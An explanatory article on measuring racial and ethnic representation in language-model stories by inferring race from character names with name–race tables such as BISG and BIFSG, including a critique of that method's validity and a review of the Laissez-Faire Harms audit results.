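# Measuring demographic skew in open-ended model outputs with race and ethnicity inferred from names

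## What is being measured, and where name-based inference comes from

Language models write stories, lesson materials and character sketches on request, and the request often says little about the characters. Researchers who study bias want to know whether, when race and ethnicity are left unspecified, some groups hardly appear or appear mainly in lesser roles. A short story often doesn't state its characters' race, but it usually names them, and in the United States many names are much more common in one group than in another. An auditor can therefore collect the names, look up how real people with those names describe their own race, and add up the results. US regulators and health researchers originally developed the look-up step to fill in race for real people whose records lack it.

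*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of this kind on five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The researchers wrote 100 prompts and ran each one 1,000 times on each model between August and November 2023, which produced 500,000 short texts. Thirty of the prompts ask for a story about students in an American classroom, so each model wrote 30,000 of those. The prompts say what the characters do but leave their race, gender and sexual orientation open. Half of the prompts also set up a difference in power, for example between a doctor and a patient in need of care, to test which characters get which role. To study race, the researchers had to work from a very long list of names, such as Sarah, John, Maria, Jamal, Priya and Hiroshi.

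### Open-ended audits and other tests of bias

A test like this one is an open-ended audit, in which the prompts leave demographics unstated and the auditor measures what the model supplies. Many studies of bias in language models instead state an identity in the prompt and examine the response. *Marked Personas* (2023), for instance, asks for a story whose main character has a given race and gender, then searches for the words that distinguish one group's stories from the others'. Some of those words are names, such as Ling and Mei in the stories about Asian characters and Juan and Maria in those about Latino ones. This kind of test can show how a model portrays a Latina woman when the prompt asks for one, but it doesn't measure how often the model includes one when the prompt leaves demographics unstated.

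Other tests use names but place them in the input. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) fills templates for decision questions with full names that suggest different races, to see whether the model's answer changes with the name. The researchers took 25 common surnames for each of four groups from Census figures and had a language model propose the first names. Human raters who were shown 198 filled templates mostly connected the names with the intended group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) puts the name in a user message that begins "My name is". Its first names come from North Carolina voter records. The researchers used unisex names for non-binary users, but for men and women they kept only names that met a 90% threshold for association with one combination of gender and ethnicity.

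A researcher who swaps names in the input can pick names that clearly signal a race or ethnicity and discard the rest. But an auditor of open-ended output has to take whatever names the model produces, including ones like Joy, which Shieh and colleagues mention as a name that people of any race might have. These ambiguous names are part of the data, and dropping them would change the result.

An auditor could instead have the model state each character's race, as one prompt in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) does. The paper's open-ended prompt asks for a story of at most 120 words about one protagonist in a given job and setting. Another version requires the story to state the protagonist's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and to repeat all four in labelled lines at the end. This removes the need to infer anything from a name, but it also raises the subject of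 demographics in the prompt, which may well change the cast the model produces. Names appear in ordinary stories anyway, so an auditor can use them without mentioning demographics in the prompt.

### From a list of names to group shares

The auditor then extracts the names, converts each name into probabilities of race and ethnicity, adds up the probabilities across all characters, and compares the totals with a reference.

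Extracting the names is nearly trivial. Shieh and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5, fine-tuned on 150 hand-labelled examples. On a test set of 4,600 generated texts, it found 99.3% of the names, and 98.1% of what it returned was correct. These errors are small compared with those the next step can introduce.

Conversion requires a name–race table, a dataset that gives, for each name, the share of its real bearers who report each race or ethnicity. The entry for a name is its name probability:

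P(race | name) = (people with the name who report that race) ÷ (all people with the name)

The table is based on self-reported race, the race or ethnicity that real people state for themselves. Shieh and colleagues took most of this data from Florida's voter registrations, which cover 27.4 million people and about 447,000 different first names.

There are two ways to total the characters in each group. Hard labeling assigns each character entirely to the most likely group for their name, as though that were certain. Fractional counting adds up the probabilities, so a character whose name is listed in the table as 60% Black and 40% White adds 0.6 to the Black total and 0.4 to the White total. Shieh and colleagues used fractional counting.

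The auditor divides each group's total by the number of characters to get the group's measured share. The auditor then compares these shares with a reference distribution, such as that of the US population, and often reports the representation ratio, which is a group's measured share divided by its reference share.

The final number is the share of each group that one would expect among real people from the table's population if they had the same names as the characters. Whether it is also the racial make-up of the cast is a separate question. The conversion from names to race and ethnicity is worth examining first, because people have relied on it for decisions about loans and health insurance for well over a decade.

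### How BISG combines a surname with an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues set out in 2009 for research on health disparities. The fullest public description of its use by a regulator is *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces fair-lending law against many consumer lenders. The report explains the steps and gives the numbers for a worked example.

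Name-based inference starts from the surname. After each recent census, the US Census Bureau has published a list of every surname with at least 100 bearers, along with the shares of bearers who are Hispanic or who are non-Hispanic and White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or multiracial. *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* contains 162,253 surnames, which cover about 90% of the population. The rest of the population has rarer surnames, almost 3.9 million of which occurred only once in the Bureau's data.

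Some surnames predict race or ethnicity much better than others. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic in the 2020 Census. The ten most common surnames among Hispanic people cover 14.2% of that group, while the ten most common among people who identify only as White cover 4.4%. Joshua Comenetz, who manages the Bureau's names project, attributes the concentration of Hispanic surnames to a single language of origin. The surname Smith alone leaves considerable doubt about a person's race. In the table that the CFPB used, from the 2000 Census, 73.35% of Smiths are White and 22.22% are Black.

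BISG reduces the doubt by bringing in the person's address. Software matches the address to a census block group, a small area made up of neighbouring blocks, or to a postal code where the address is less precise. The analyst then works out what fraction of each group's national adult population lives in that area, and combines the two pieces of information with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

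P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all six groups and makes the six probabilities add up to one. P(r | s) comes from the surname list. P(g | r) is the fraction of group r that lives in area g.

The CFPB's example is a person named Smith who lives in California. Almost 28% of the country's Hispanic adults live in California, but only about 6% of its Black adults do. Knowing that Smith lives there raises the probability that the person is Hispanic from 1.56% to 5.37% and lowers the probability that the person is Black from 22.22% to 16.61%. The shift is modest because a state is a coarse unit. Real applications use much smaller areas, where the address can matter more than the name.

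We can illustrate this by applying the same surname figures and the CFPB's national population totals to two invented neighbourhoods of 1,000 adults each. Neighbourhood A is mostly White and Neighbourhood B is mostly Black.

| Group | Share of all Smiths | Adults in A | Adults in B | Smith in A | Smith in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 850 | 150 | 88.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | 22.22% | 50 | 750 | 9.1% | 87.7% |
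| Hispanic | 1.56% | 60 | 70 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 30 | 10 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 8 | 17 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The United States has about 0.30 Black Smiths for every White Smith. Neighbourhood A is home to 5.4 of every million White adults in the country and 1.8 of every million Black adults, so we multiply the national ratio by 1.8 ÷ 5.4, or about a third, to get a ratio of 0.10 there. Neighbourhood B is home to 0.95 of every million White adults and 27.3 of every million Black adults, so the multiplier is almost 29 and the ratio is 8.7.

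The calculation needs the national totals because a group's base rate, its share of the population from which people come, should enter only once. Multiplying the surname shares directly by the neighbourhood's racial make-up would count the country's White majority twice, once through the surname table and once through the neighbourhood. This would put the Smith in Neighbourhood B at 60% Black instead of 88%.

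The formula also assumes that surname and place of residence are independent given race, meaning that once we know a person's race, knowing their surname doesn't help predict where they live. BISG needs this assumption because the second term should be the chance that a person of a given race and surname lives in the area. No public table contains this, so BISG uses the chance for the race as a whole. The CFPB notes that the assumption could fail if, for example, Black people named Jones were more likely to live in a certain neighbourhood than either Black people in general or people named Jones in general.

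There are good reasons to expect such failures. Greengard and Gelman (2024) point out in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. For a person named Kim in Fort Lee, the formula uses the proportion of all Asian Americans who live in the town, but the proportion of Asian American Kims who live there is higher, so the formula gives the address too little weight. The same problem arises when families live near their relatives.

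Greengard and Gelman isolated the effect of the independence assumption with Florida's voter file, which holds names, addresses and self-reported race. They took all of BISG's inputs from the population they were predicting, so no error could come from outdated or mismatched tables. The method still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties. The assumption therefore matters in practice, although the approximation is good enough for many purposes.

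### Adding first names

Surnames separate Black from White Americans rather poorly, as Smith shows. First names often do better, and an extension of the method, Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), adds them. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for a person with first name f:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(f | r′) × P(g | r′)

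The new term, P(f | r), is the fraction of group r with that first name. Suppose a first name is four times as common among Black adults as among everybody else. For a Smith in mostly White Neighbourhood A, having this name raises the probability of being Black from 9% to about 29%. The formula now needs a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and place are all independent of one another given race. Parents who choose a first name to match the language of their surname would violate it.

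Adding first names to BISG improved its estimates modestly. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, cite a test by Ioan Voicu, who introduced BIFSG in 2018, on 279,000 mortgage applications. For Black applicants, the correlation between the estimated probability and reported race rose from 0.71 with BISG to 0.75 with BIFSG. The first-name data were also limited at the time, because the Census Bureau had published no first names for decades and the method depended on a list that Konstantinos Tzioumis had compiled from mortgage applications. Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, counts about 2.7 million observations behind that list, which is few for a country with tens of thousands of first names in regular use.

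Voter files have since filled much of the gap. Several Southern states ask people for their race when they register to vote, and the records also contain full names. In *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) combined the files of Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, which held nearly 38 million registered voters in early 2021. More than 90% of those voters had reported their race. The resulting tables cover 136,000 first names, 125,000 middle names and 338,000 surnames, and leave out any name that appears fewer than 25 times. In a separate test that held out each of these states in turn, the larger tables cut the share of voters whom BISG put in the wrong group from 16.7% to 13.2%.

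Li went further and compiled more than a million distinct first names from voter data for all 50 states. But most states do not ask voters for their race, so most of the labels come from a commercial "ethnicity" field in the data. Of the 7.7 million people Li counts as Asian, only about 575,000 had identified themselves as Asian. Li also trained a neural network that reads a name letter by letter and estimates the bearer's race. The main advantage of such a classifier is that it returns a probability for any string of letters, including names that no table contains.

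In April 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau published *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), which provides tables of 156,621 last names and, for the first time since 1990, first names (53,615). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) confirms that the first-name tables include counts by race and Hispanic origin. The files do not link first names to last names, so auditors cannot use them to test how far the independence assumption holds. But auditors who have only first names now have a census-based first-name table, which Shieh and colleagues looked for in 2023 and could not find. Which table suits which purpose depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

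### What regulators and health researchers do with it

The CFPB needed BISG because US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, but for car loans and most other credit it also generally prohibits them from asking applicants their race. An examiner checking whether a lender charges Black borrowers more therefore has no record of which borrowers are Black. Federal law does require mortgage lenders to collect race and ethnicity, so the CFPB used mortgage applications to check the method it was already applying to other loans.

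The test began with 216,798 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. About 12% were excluded, nearly all because the surname was not on the Census list, leaving 190,435. Of these applicants, 11,073 had reported that they were Hispanic. Adding up the BISG probabilities gave 11,516, which is 4% too many. The CFPB suspected that the estimate was too high because its probabilities reflected the whole population, and mortgage applicants are more often White than the population is. When the analysts instead counted only applicants with a probability of at least 80% as Hispanic, they got 8,314, a quarter too few. In its own analyses the CFPB used the probabilities directly, and it treated the statistical results as only one factor in a review.

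Greengard and Gelman mention that the CFPB and the Department of Justice based their $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Financial partly on BISG estimates. Xin and colleagues describe the dispute that followed over whether inferred race could support such consequential cases. They also note that the approach is spreading to insurance, where Colorado's draft rules and a New York circular allow for the possibility that insurers will infer race to test their pricing for unfair discrimination. The legal question of whether to permit this is separate from the accuracy of the estimates.

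In health care, the usual problem is that people leave the question blank. Branham, Finegold and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, studied HealthCare.gov, the federal website where Americans buy health insurance. Between 2015 and 2021, race or ethnicity was missing for 31.5% of the plans people selected there. The researchers first filled gaps from the same person's answers in other years, which reduced the figure to 22.2%. For the rest, they used a modified form of BIFSG and adjusted its probabilities to match the pattern among enrollees who had answered. They kept six probabilities for each person, adding up to one, rather than assigning the person to a single group.

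Filling in the missing answers in the 2021 data raised the share of the website's enrollees identified as Black from 6.2% to 11.3% and the Hispanic share from 12.5% to 22.6%. The White share rose proportionately less, from 38.7% to 54.0%. People who skipped the question were disproportionately Black or Hispanic. Branham and colleagues acknowledge that this conclusion assumes the people who skipped it resemble respondents with the same names who live in the same areas.

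Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is another established user. Branham and colleagues describe filling in race as common in Medicare data and cite a 2019 article on doing so to compare standard measures of health-care quality across groups. Greengard and Gelman explain that the Medicare version of BISG relaxes the independence assumption and adds other demographic information. Health researchers can do this because they often have self-reported race for much of the population they study and can fit a model to it.

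Smith, Wuellner and Marcum (2023), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, applied BISG to 819,234 injury claims in Washington State, where the claims system usually does not record race. They summed the probabilities for each group and stressed that the method is not meant to assign a race to any individual record. They found that Black workers' rate of accepted claims was at least 2.3 times that of White workers in every sector, and 14 times in farming, forestry and fishing. These rates call for caution because the number of claims by Black workers comes from BISG, while the number of Black workers comes from a federal labour survey. If BISG attributes too many claims to Black workers, their claim rate will be too high, and nothing in the claims data would reveal the error.

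*Trends in medical debt in the United States* (Adia, Guadamuz and colleagues, 2026) analysed credit reports for 23 million adults from 2016 to 2022, which also held no self-reported race. A credit bureau had run BISG on surnames and addresses, and the researchers labelled each borrower with the most probable group. In 2022, 11.2% of Black borrowers had new medical debt in collections, against 5.9% of White borrowers. The researchers found the same differences between groups when they used the probabilities as weights instead. This suggests that the choice between labels and weights mattered little, but it is weaker evidence that BISG is accurate, since both analyses would share any error in the probabilities. For BISG's accuracy, the researchers relied on earlier validation elsewhere.

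These projects differ in how they count and how much they can verify, but they share three main conditions. The records belong to real people, each with a surname and an address. The results describe groups, and nobody's treatment depends on whether a particular guess was right. Some people in the same data or in a comparable population have stated their own race, so an analyst can measure the method's error.

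### What generated stories leave out

An open-ended audit can use the name–race table but has to do without most of the rest of the method, starting with the address. A story may be set in Chicago, but its characters were not drawn from the city's population and cannot be assigned to a block group. Without the address, BISG is simply the surname table, which is less accurate. In the CFPB's mortgage data, for example, the correlation with reported race for Black applicants was 0.70 for BISG and 0.40 for the surname alone. In the earlier example, the Smiths of Neighbourhoods A and B become indistinguishable, and each counts as 73% White and 22% Black.

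The surname is usually missing as well. In the texts Shieh and colleagues collected, 90.9% of the responses referred to characters by first name only. The formula then reduces from three sources of evidence to a single look-up, P(race | first name), and the base rate has more influence. A first-name table from Florida reflects Florida's racial make-up, and there is no neighbourhood information to correct for that.

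Better tables would not remove the remaining difference. The CFPB could compare its estimate of 11,516 Hispanic mortgage applicants with a true number, because 11,073 applicants had identified themselves as Hispanic. A character called Maria in a generated story has no self-reported ethnicity to compare with an estimate. The probability assigned to her name describes the real women called Maria in the table, not the character.

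## What race means for a character who does not exist

In Shieh and colleagues' table, 72.3% of people named Maria are Hispanic. When an auditor applies that figure to a character, it could mean any of four things, each of which requires different evidence.

| What the figure might describe | The claim about a character called Maria | What could test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | There is a 72.3% chance that she would call herself Hispanic | Her own answer, which does not exist |
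| Perceived race | 72.3% of readers take her to be Hispanic | A survey of readers |
| "Intended" race | There is a 72.3% chance that the model was writing a Hispanic character | The rest of the story, or the race the same model gives Maria when it has to state one |
| Statistical association | 72.3% of the real people in the table who share her name are Hispanic | The table itself |

A fictional character cannot report its race, so the obvious definition, self-reported race, does not apply. *Who Should Be Generated?* concludes that no single output can be an error, because there is no true demographic identity for it to get wrong. An auditor's guess about a character's race cannot be right or wrong either, so accuracy in the usual sense, the share of guesses that match the truth, cannot be measured. An auditor can still evaluate the distribution over many outputs. If a group never appears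 in thousands of stories about doctors, its absence may matter even though each story is unobjectionable.

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who work with names often confuse how people identify with how others perceive them. One of their examples is Mohammad's 2020 study of the computational linguistics literature, which used names to examine both who writes papers and who gets cited. Authorship concerns the authors' own identity, but citation may depend more on what other researchers assume about an author they have never met, which can differ from how that author identifies.

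### When the output names real people

Suppose a model lists great basketball players and includes Michael Jordan. A name–race table will probably count him as mostly White, which is a mistake. Recommended authors, cited scientists and historical figures in a lesson plan are similar cases. These people are real, and many have described their own race, so an auditor can check the inference against what they said.

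Gautam and colleagues cite a test of name-based inference by Lockhart and colleagues, who collected self-reported race and gender from nearly 20,000 social science authors. The inferences were wrong for between 4.6% and 86% of them, depending on the tool. These error rates apply only to similar populations. Gautam and colleagues hold that results in a new setting "should not be taken seriously" without self-reported data to check them.

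That rule is about identity. Taken literally, it would exclude every audit of fictional characters, because nobody can ask a character how they identify. Gautam and colleagues allow that some names may be a more valid measure of how people perceive a person than of how that person identifies. If an audit of stories makes a claim about perception instead, the auditors can ask readers how they perceive the characters.

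### The argument for the method

Shieh and colleagues accept self-identification as the gold standard for real people. They write in their supplement that, for fictional characters, they measure "observed identity" from the perspective of the language models, to the degree that the models count as authors of the text. This is close to the "intended" race in the table above.

The racial proportions for each name come from Florida's voters and contain no information about the models. They indicate which race a model associates with a character only if the model connects names with races in roughly the proportions found in Florida. That is plausible for strongly associated names, since models asked for Asian characters produce names like Ling and Mei. An auditor could test it by collecting stories in which a model has to state each character's race, counting how often each name appears with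 each race, and comparing the result with the voter table. This would measure the model's associations without assuming that it has intentions.

The harms that concern Shieh and colleagues, however, happen to readers. They choose names as evidence because psychological experiments have used words, including surnames such as Chang and Wong, to activate stereotypes in people who see them. A claim about such effects requires perceived race. The case for using a name–race table to support it runs as follows:

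1. Names signal race to readers.
2. The shares in a table of real bearers approximate that signal.
3. The remaining differences between the table and readers' perceptions cancel out over many outputs.
4. So the totals measure how often readers meet characters from each group.

The conclusion depends on the premise that errors cancel out, because a table could be roughly right for each name and still bias every total in the same direction.

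### Whether names signal race to readers

Researchers who study hiring discrimination have tested which race people infer from names, because they often send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with first names. Each person saw 20 of 200 names taken from New York State birth records for 1994 to 2012. Eighty were names given mostly by Black mothers, with two exceptions, another 80 were given mostly by White mothers, and 40 were Hispanic names. Some respondents saw only first names, and others also saw a surname typical of one group. Respondents typed their own answers and could write "none".

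Without a surname, respondents identified the Black names as Black 75.0% of the time and the White names as White 87.3% of the time. A surname typical of the same group raised these figures to 82.5% and 92.4%. A White surname lowered the figure for the Black names to 66.5%.

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, tested 600 full names in three surveys with 4,026 respondents, who made more than 44,000 judgements. They built the names from common first names and surnames distinctive of one group. Respondents did not all agree on even the best-recognised names: 93.1% saw Thomas Wagner as White, 91% saw Wei Li as Asian, 89.1% saw Lakisha Jackson as Black and 87.5% saw Julio Perez as Hispanic.

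So distinctive names do signal race, but noisily. Both surveys asked about race directly, though, and someone reading a story about two friends who go shopping may not think about the characters' race at all. Most names are also less distinctive than these. Gaddis calculates that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York in those years had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. A model could therefore write many characters called Joshua and Kayla whom it would describe as Black if asked, and readers could not tell from the names. Counting by name would then seriously undercount Black characters in the model's "intended" cast, but this is not an error if the claim is about what readers encounter.

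### Whether the tables match what readers perceive

The tables rank names reasonably well. In Gaddis's data, respondents were more likely to perceive a name as Black when a larger share of its bearers had Black mothers. But the tables' numbers can be much too high or too low.

Shieh and colleagues' table lists the name Jamal as 73.4% Black, and 80% of the Jamals in the New York records have Black mothers. But more than 95% of Gaddis's respondents perceived the name as Black when it came with a Black surname. Fractional counting would count a character with such a name as about three-quarters of a Black character, even though nearly every reader sees the character as Black.

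The name Wei Li shows the opposite pattern. Crabtree and colleagues chose Asian first names and surnames whose bearers were at least 90% Asian. If two such names are independent given race, and most of their other bearers are White, the BIFSG formula without an address gives a probability above 99% that the person is Asian. Respondents judged Wei Li to be Asian only 91% of the time.

Social class explains part of the gap between the race of a name's bearers and the race people perceive. In New York, almost the same share of the mothers who chose DaQuan and Jabari were Black (91.8% and 92.1%), but only 12.8% of those who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% for Jabari. Across all the Black names in the study, respondents recognised 91.8% of those in the lowest quarter by mothers' education and 59.5% of those in the highest. Differences in the share of bearers who are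 Black could account for part of that gap, but when Gaddis's regression holds that share constant, the odds that a respondent perceived a name as Black are still about 6.6 times as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest.

This is a problem for the premise that errors cancel out. Two models could each produce 100 characters whose names are 92% Black in the table, with one model favouring names from the lowest quarter by mothers' education and the other favouring names from the highest. The table would give a count of 92 Black characters for both. But if readers perceive 92 of the first model's characters as Black, Gaddis's odds imply that they perceive only about 63 of the second model's that way. Generating more stories would make both totals more precise but would not reduce this error.

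Readers also differ in how they perceive names. Crabtree and colleagues found that respondents identified names from their own group 85% of the time and names from other groups 71% of the time. In Gaddis's survey, Black respondents recognised 79.6% of the Black names, while Asian respondents recognised 67.7%. How often readers take a character to be Black therefore depends on who is reading, and a single table cannot represent that variation.

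Names also convey more than race. Respondents in the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues judged people with Hispanic names to be about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and income. A reader's reaction to a character called Maria may well depend as much on presuming she is an immigrant as on presuming she is Latina, and a count of names by race does not separate the two.

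For claims about readers, a table of which race people associate with each name would be a better measure. Existing tables are small. Gaddis tested 200 first names, while the models in the audit by Shieh and colleagues produced 2,928. But Sarah and John alone account for about a quarter of that audit's named characters, so a survey of a few hundred well-chosen names could cover a large share of the characters. Some comparisons also need less precision. If a model makes Maria the struggling student far more often than the star, the disparity exists whether 72% or 90% of readers see her as Latina.

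### Four hard cases

Suppose a table lists Joy as 30% Black, and a model writes 1,000 stories about a character with that name. Fractional counting gives 300 Black characters, which is a reasonable estimate for 1,000 real Joys from the table's population. But the stories may not distinguish one Joy from another, and a reader might picture all 1,000 the same way or give none of them a race. Respondents in Gaddis's survey answered "none" 4.8% of the time, and would probably do so more often for names less distinctive than the ones Gaddis chose. Name–race tables have no such category. An auditor concerned with perception should report these characters separately as ambiguous, but the count of 300 is defensible as a statistical association.

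Shieh and colleagues match characters by first name, so Sarah Chen counts as mostly White, though readers are likely to disagree. In the software documentation for the 600-name dataset, Kim and Crabtree list May Chen and Dan Yang, names that respondents perceived as Asian 87.8% and 84.8% of the time despite the English first names. Gaddis found an even stronger surname effect, with respondents perceiving White first names as White only 17.8% of the time when a Hispanic surname followed. Ignoring surnames has a limited effect on the totals in Shieh and colleagues' audit because nine in ten responses contain only first names, but when a story does give a surname, it is the more informative part of the name.

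If a story describes a character named John as Black, the table's figure of 88.0% White for that name is irrelevant, because the description tells readers his race and is the best evidence of what the model "intended". In one ChatGPT 4 story from Shieh and colleagues' data, a character called Dale is introduced as Native American and teaches a friend to make dream catchers. Hardly any name in the audit exceeds 10% for that group, so Dale's name would add at most about a tenth of a Native American character to the count. The researchers searched the stories for explicit terms such as "Native American" to find characters whom the name count would miss.

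Other researchers rely on explicit statements alone. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) describes an extraction step that returns a main character's gender and nationality or ethnicity only where the story mentions them. This worked because its stories always stated gender and nationality. *Who Should Be Generated?* likewise tells its extractor not to infer identity from names, occupations or cultural cues. In a human check, the extractor's average precision was 0.905 and its recall 0.945. But when the prompts left demographics open, the researchers could not report race for a common set of prompts across all six models, apparently because too few stories stated it. Relying on explicit statements avoids doubtful inferences, but it may leave almost no data when prompts don't specify demographics, which is the setting that matters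 most for an open-ended audit.

Combining the two approaches can overcount non-White characters. Suppose the stories contain 1,000 characters named John and describe 100 of them as Black. The table alone would predict 120 non-White characters. If the auditor records the 100 described as Black and applies the table to the other 900, the table adds another 108, for a total of 208. If the model usually mentions race when a character isn't White, most of the 108 are spurious, because the Johns whose race goes unstated are more often White than Johns in general.

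If a story set in Lagos has characters named John, Grace and Samuel, probabilities based on Florida's voters would label the cast largely White. Readers who know the setting will presumably picture Black Nigerians. Even with correct probabilities, the categories would be wrong, because nearly everyone in Lagos would count as Black, and a Nigerian reader might care more about whether a character is Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* notes a similar problem with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a single national origin covers groups with different cultures, religions and languages.

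The name alone may not tell an auditor which country's table to use. *Insidious by Design* (2026) examined how four models continue stories about characters with South African names. The models tended to place characters with Black African names in townships or on the urban fringe, but did not do so for an English-origin name. Given one name without any context, ChatGPT placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. Shieh and colleagues limit this problem by putting the word "American" in every prompt, and they suggest that studies elsewhere replace US racial categories with locally relevant ones, such as caste. For the Lagos story, that would mean using Nigerian name data sorted by the groups that Nigerians recognise.

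## Audits that have used the method

Shieh and colleagues faced most of these questions in their audit of 500,000 stories. After the 2024 preprint, they published a two-page conference abstract in October 2025. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, is the longest account. Its supplement gives the ratios for every model and group, and counts for the most common names, so a reader can recompute the headline figures, some of which hold up much better than others.

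### What the prompts asked for

The 100 prompts cover 50 scenarios: 15 in classrooms, 15 in workplaces, and 20 between friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each scenario has a neutral version and a version with unequal roles. One neutral classroom prompt asks for a story about an American student who excels in science class. In the unequal version, an American star student mentors a struggling student. In another scenario, two partners go on a date in the neutral version, and one of them pays the bill in the unequal version. Shieh and colleagues call the character who helps, pays or gives instructions "dominant" and the other character "subordinate".

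The wording of these prompts could affect the results. The neutral classroom and workplace prompts nearly all describe someone succeeding, such as a teacher who is granted tenure, so they measure who appears in successful roles rather than who appears in general. The unequal prompts call only the dominant character "American" and also mention that character first. A prompt about an American software developer who mentors a new employee may suggest that the employee is not American. PaLM 2 responded to that prompt with a story in which John, an American developer, mentors Priya, his new Indian employee. Some of the difference between the roles may therefore come from the prompts, and an auditor could measure how much by reversing the order of the characters and by applying "American" to both of them or to neither.

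### Matching the names to groups

The researchers fine-tuned the extraction model mainly because of pronouns. Without fine-tuning, ChatGPT 3.5 found 97.2% of the names but only 80.4% of the gender references, partly because it often confused a single character called "they" with a group. Fine-tuning raised the share of gender references it found to 97.0%. The name–race tables covered all but 96 of the 612,181 named characters in the stories.

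Florida's voter file has no category for Middle Eastern or North African people, and it combines Pacific Islanders with Asians. For these two groups, Shieh and colleagues used a dataset of 706,165 living people with Wikipedia biographies. They assigned 26,738 people from countries such as Egypt, Iran, Israel and Turkey to the Middle Eastern or North African group, and 2,797 people from places such as Fiji, Guam and Samoa to the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group. The table's figure of 71.2% for Ahmed is the share of people named Ahmed in the Wikipedia dataset who come from one of those Middle Eastern or North African countries.

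The Wikipedia figures are based on the nationality of notable people around the world, while the Florida figures are based on the self-reported race of American voters. The Pacific list has no entry for Hawaii, so it would miss a Native Hawaiian whom Wikipedia describes only as American. It also has fewer than two people per first name, with 2,797 people and 1,808 different first names. For Middle Eastern or North African characters, even the reference share comes from Wikipedia (26,738 ÷ 706,165, or 3.8%), because the Census had no such category. The results for these two groups are therefore weaker evidence than the results for Black, Hispanic or Asian characters.

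### Who appears in the neutral stories

For n named characters and a group's share p* of the US population, the measured share and the representation ratio are:

p(group) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ P(group | nameᵢ)

R_rep(group) = p(group) ÷ p*(group)

The White share of characters ranged from 71.0% in ChatGPT 3.5's classroom stories to 84.1% in PaLM 2's relationship stories. Even the lowest share was 1.21 times the White share of the US population in 2022, which was 58.9%. No other group exceeded 13.2% of characters for any model or setting.

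The table shows the median ratio across the five models, calculated from the values in the supplement.

| Group | Classroom | Workplace | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Black | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Asian | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
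| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Florida's population does not fully explain the surplus of White characters. About 63.9% of the people in the voter file are White, so a model that picked names at random from the file would score about 64%. The five models scored 7 to 20 percentage points higher.

A cast of characters all called Sarah would count as only 83.1% White, and a cast of Johns as 88.0%. PaLM 2's figure of 84.1% could therefore come from stories in which hardly any name suggests another group.

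The ratios for American Indian or Alaska Native characters reflect the table used to infer race from names more than the models' choice of names. They stay between 0.24 and 0.34 across all 15 combinations of model and setting, while the ratios for Asian characters range from 0.16 to 0.71. Every common American name has a small share of Native American bearers, so whichever of these names a model uses most, the inferred Native American share is between 0.3% and 0.45% of the cast, against a reference share of 1.3%.

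A text search provides better evidence for this group. Shieh and colleagues found the term "Native American" in 109 of the 500,000 stories, "Inuit" in 13, "Navajo" in 8 and "Cherokee" in 7. In 68 of the 109, Native Americans appeared only as a historical topic that students were learning about. In 12 of the 13 Inuit portrayals, the Inuit character was a sick patient.

### Who gets the subordinate role

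For the prompts with unequal roles, the researchers calculate a subordination ratio:

R_sub(group) = p(group | subordinate role) ÷ p(group | dominant role)

A value above 1 means the group makes up a larger share of subordinate characters than of dominant ones. A group can also be defined by both race and gender. In the workplace stories, the median across models was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for White men.

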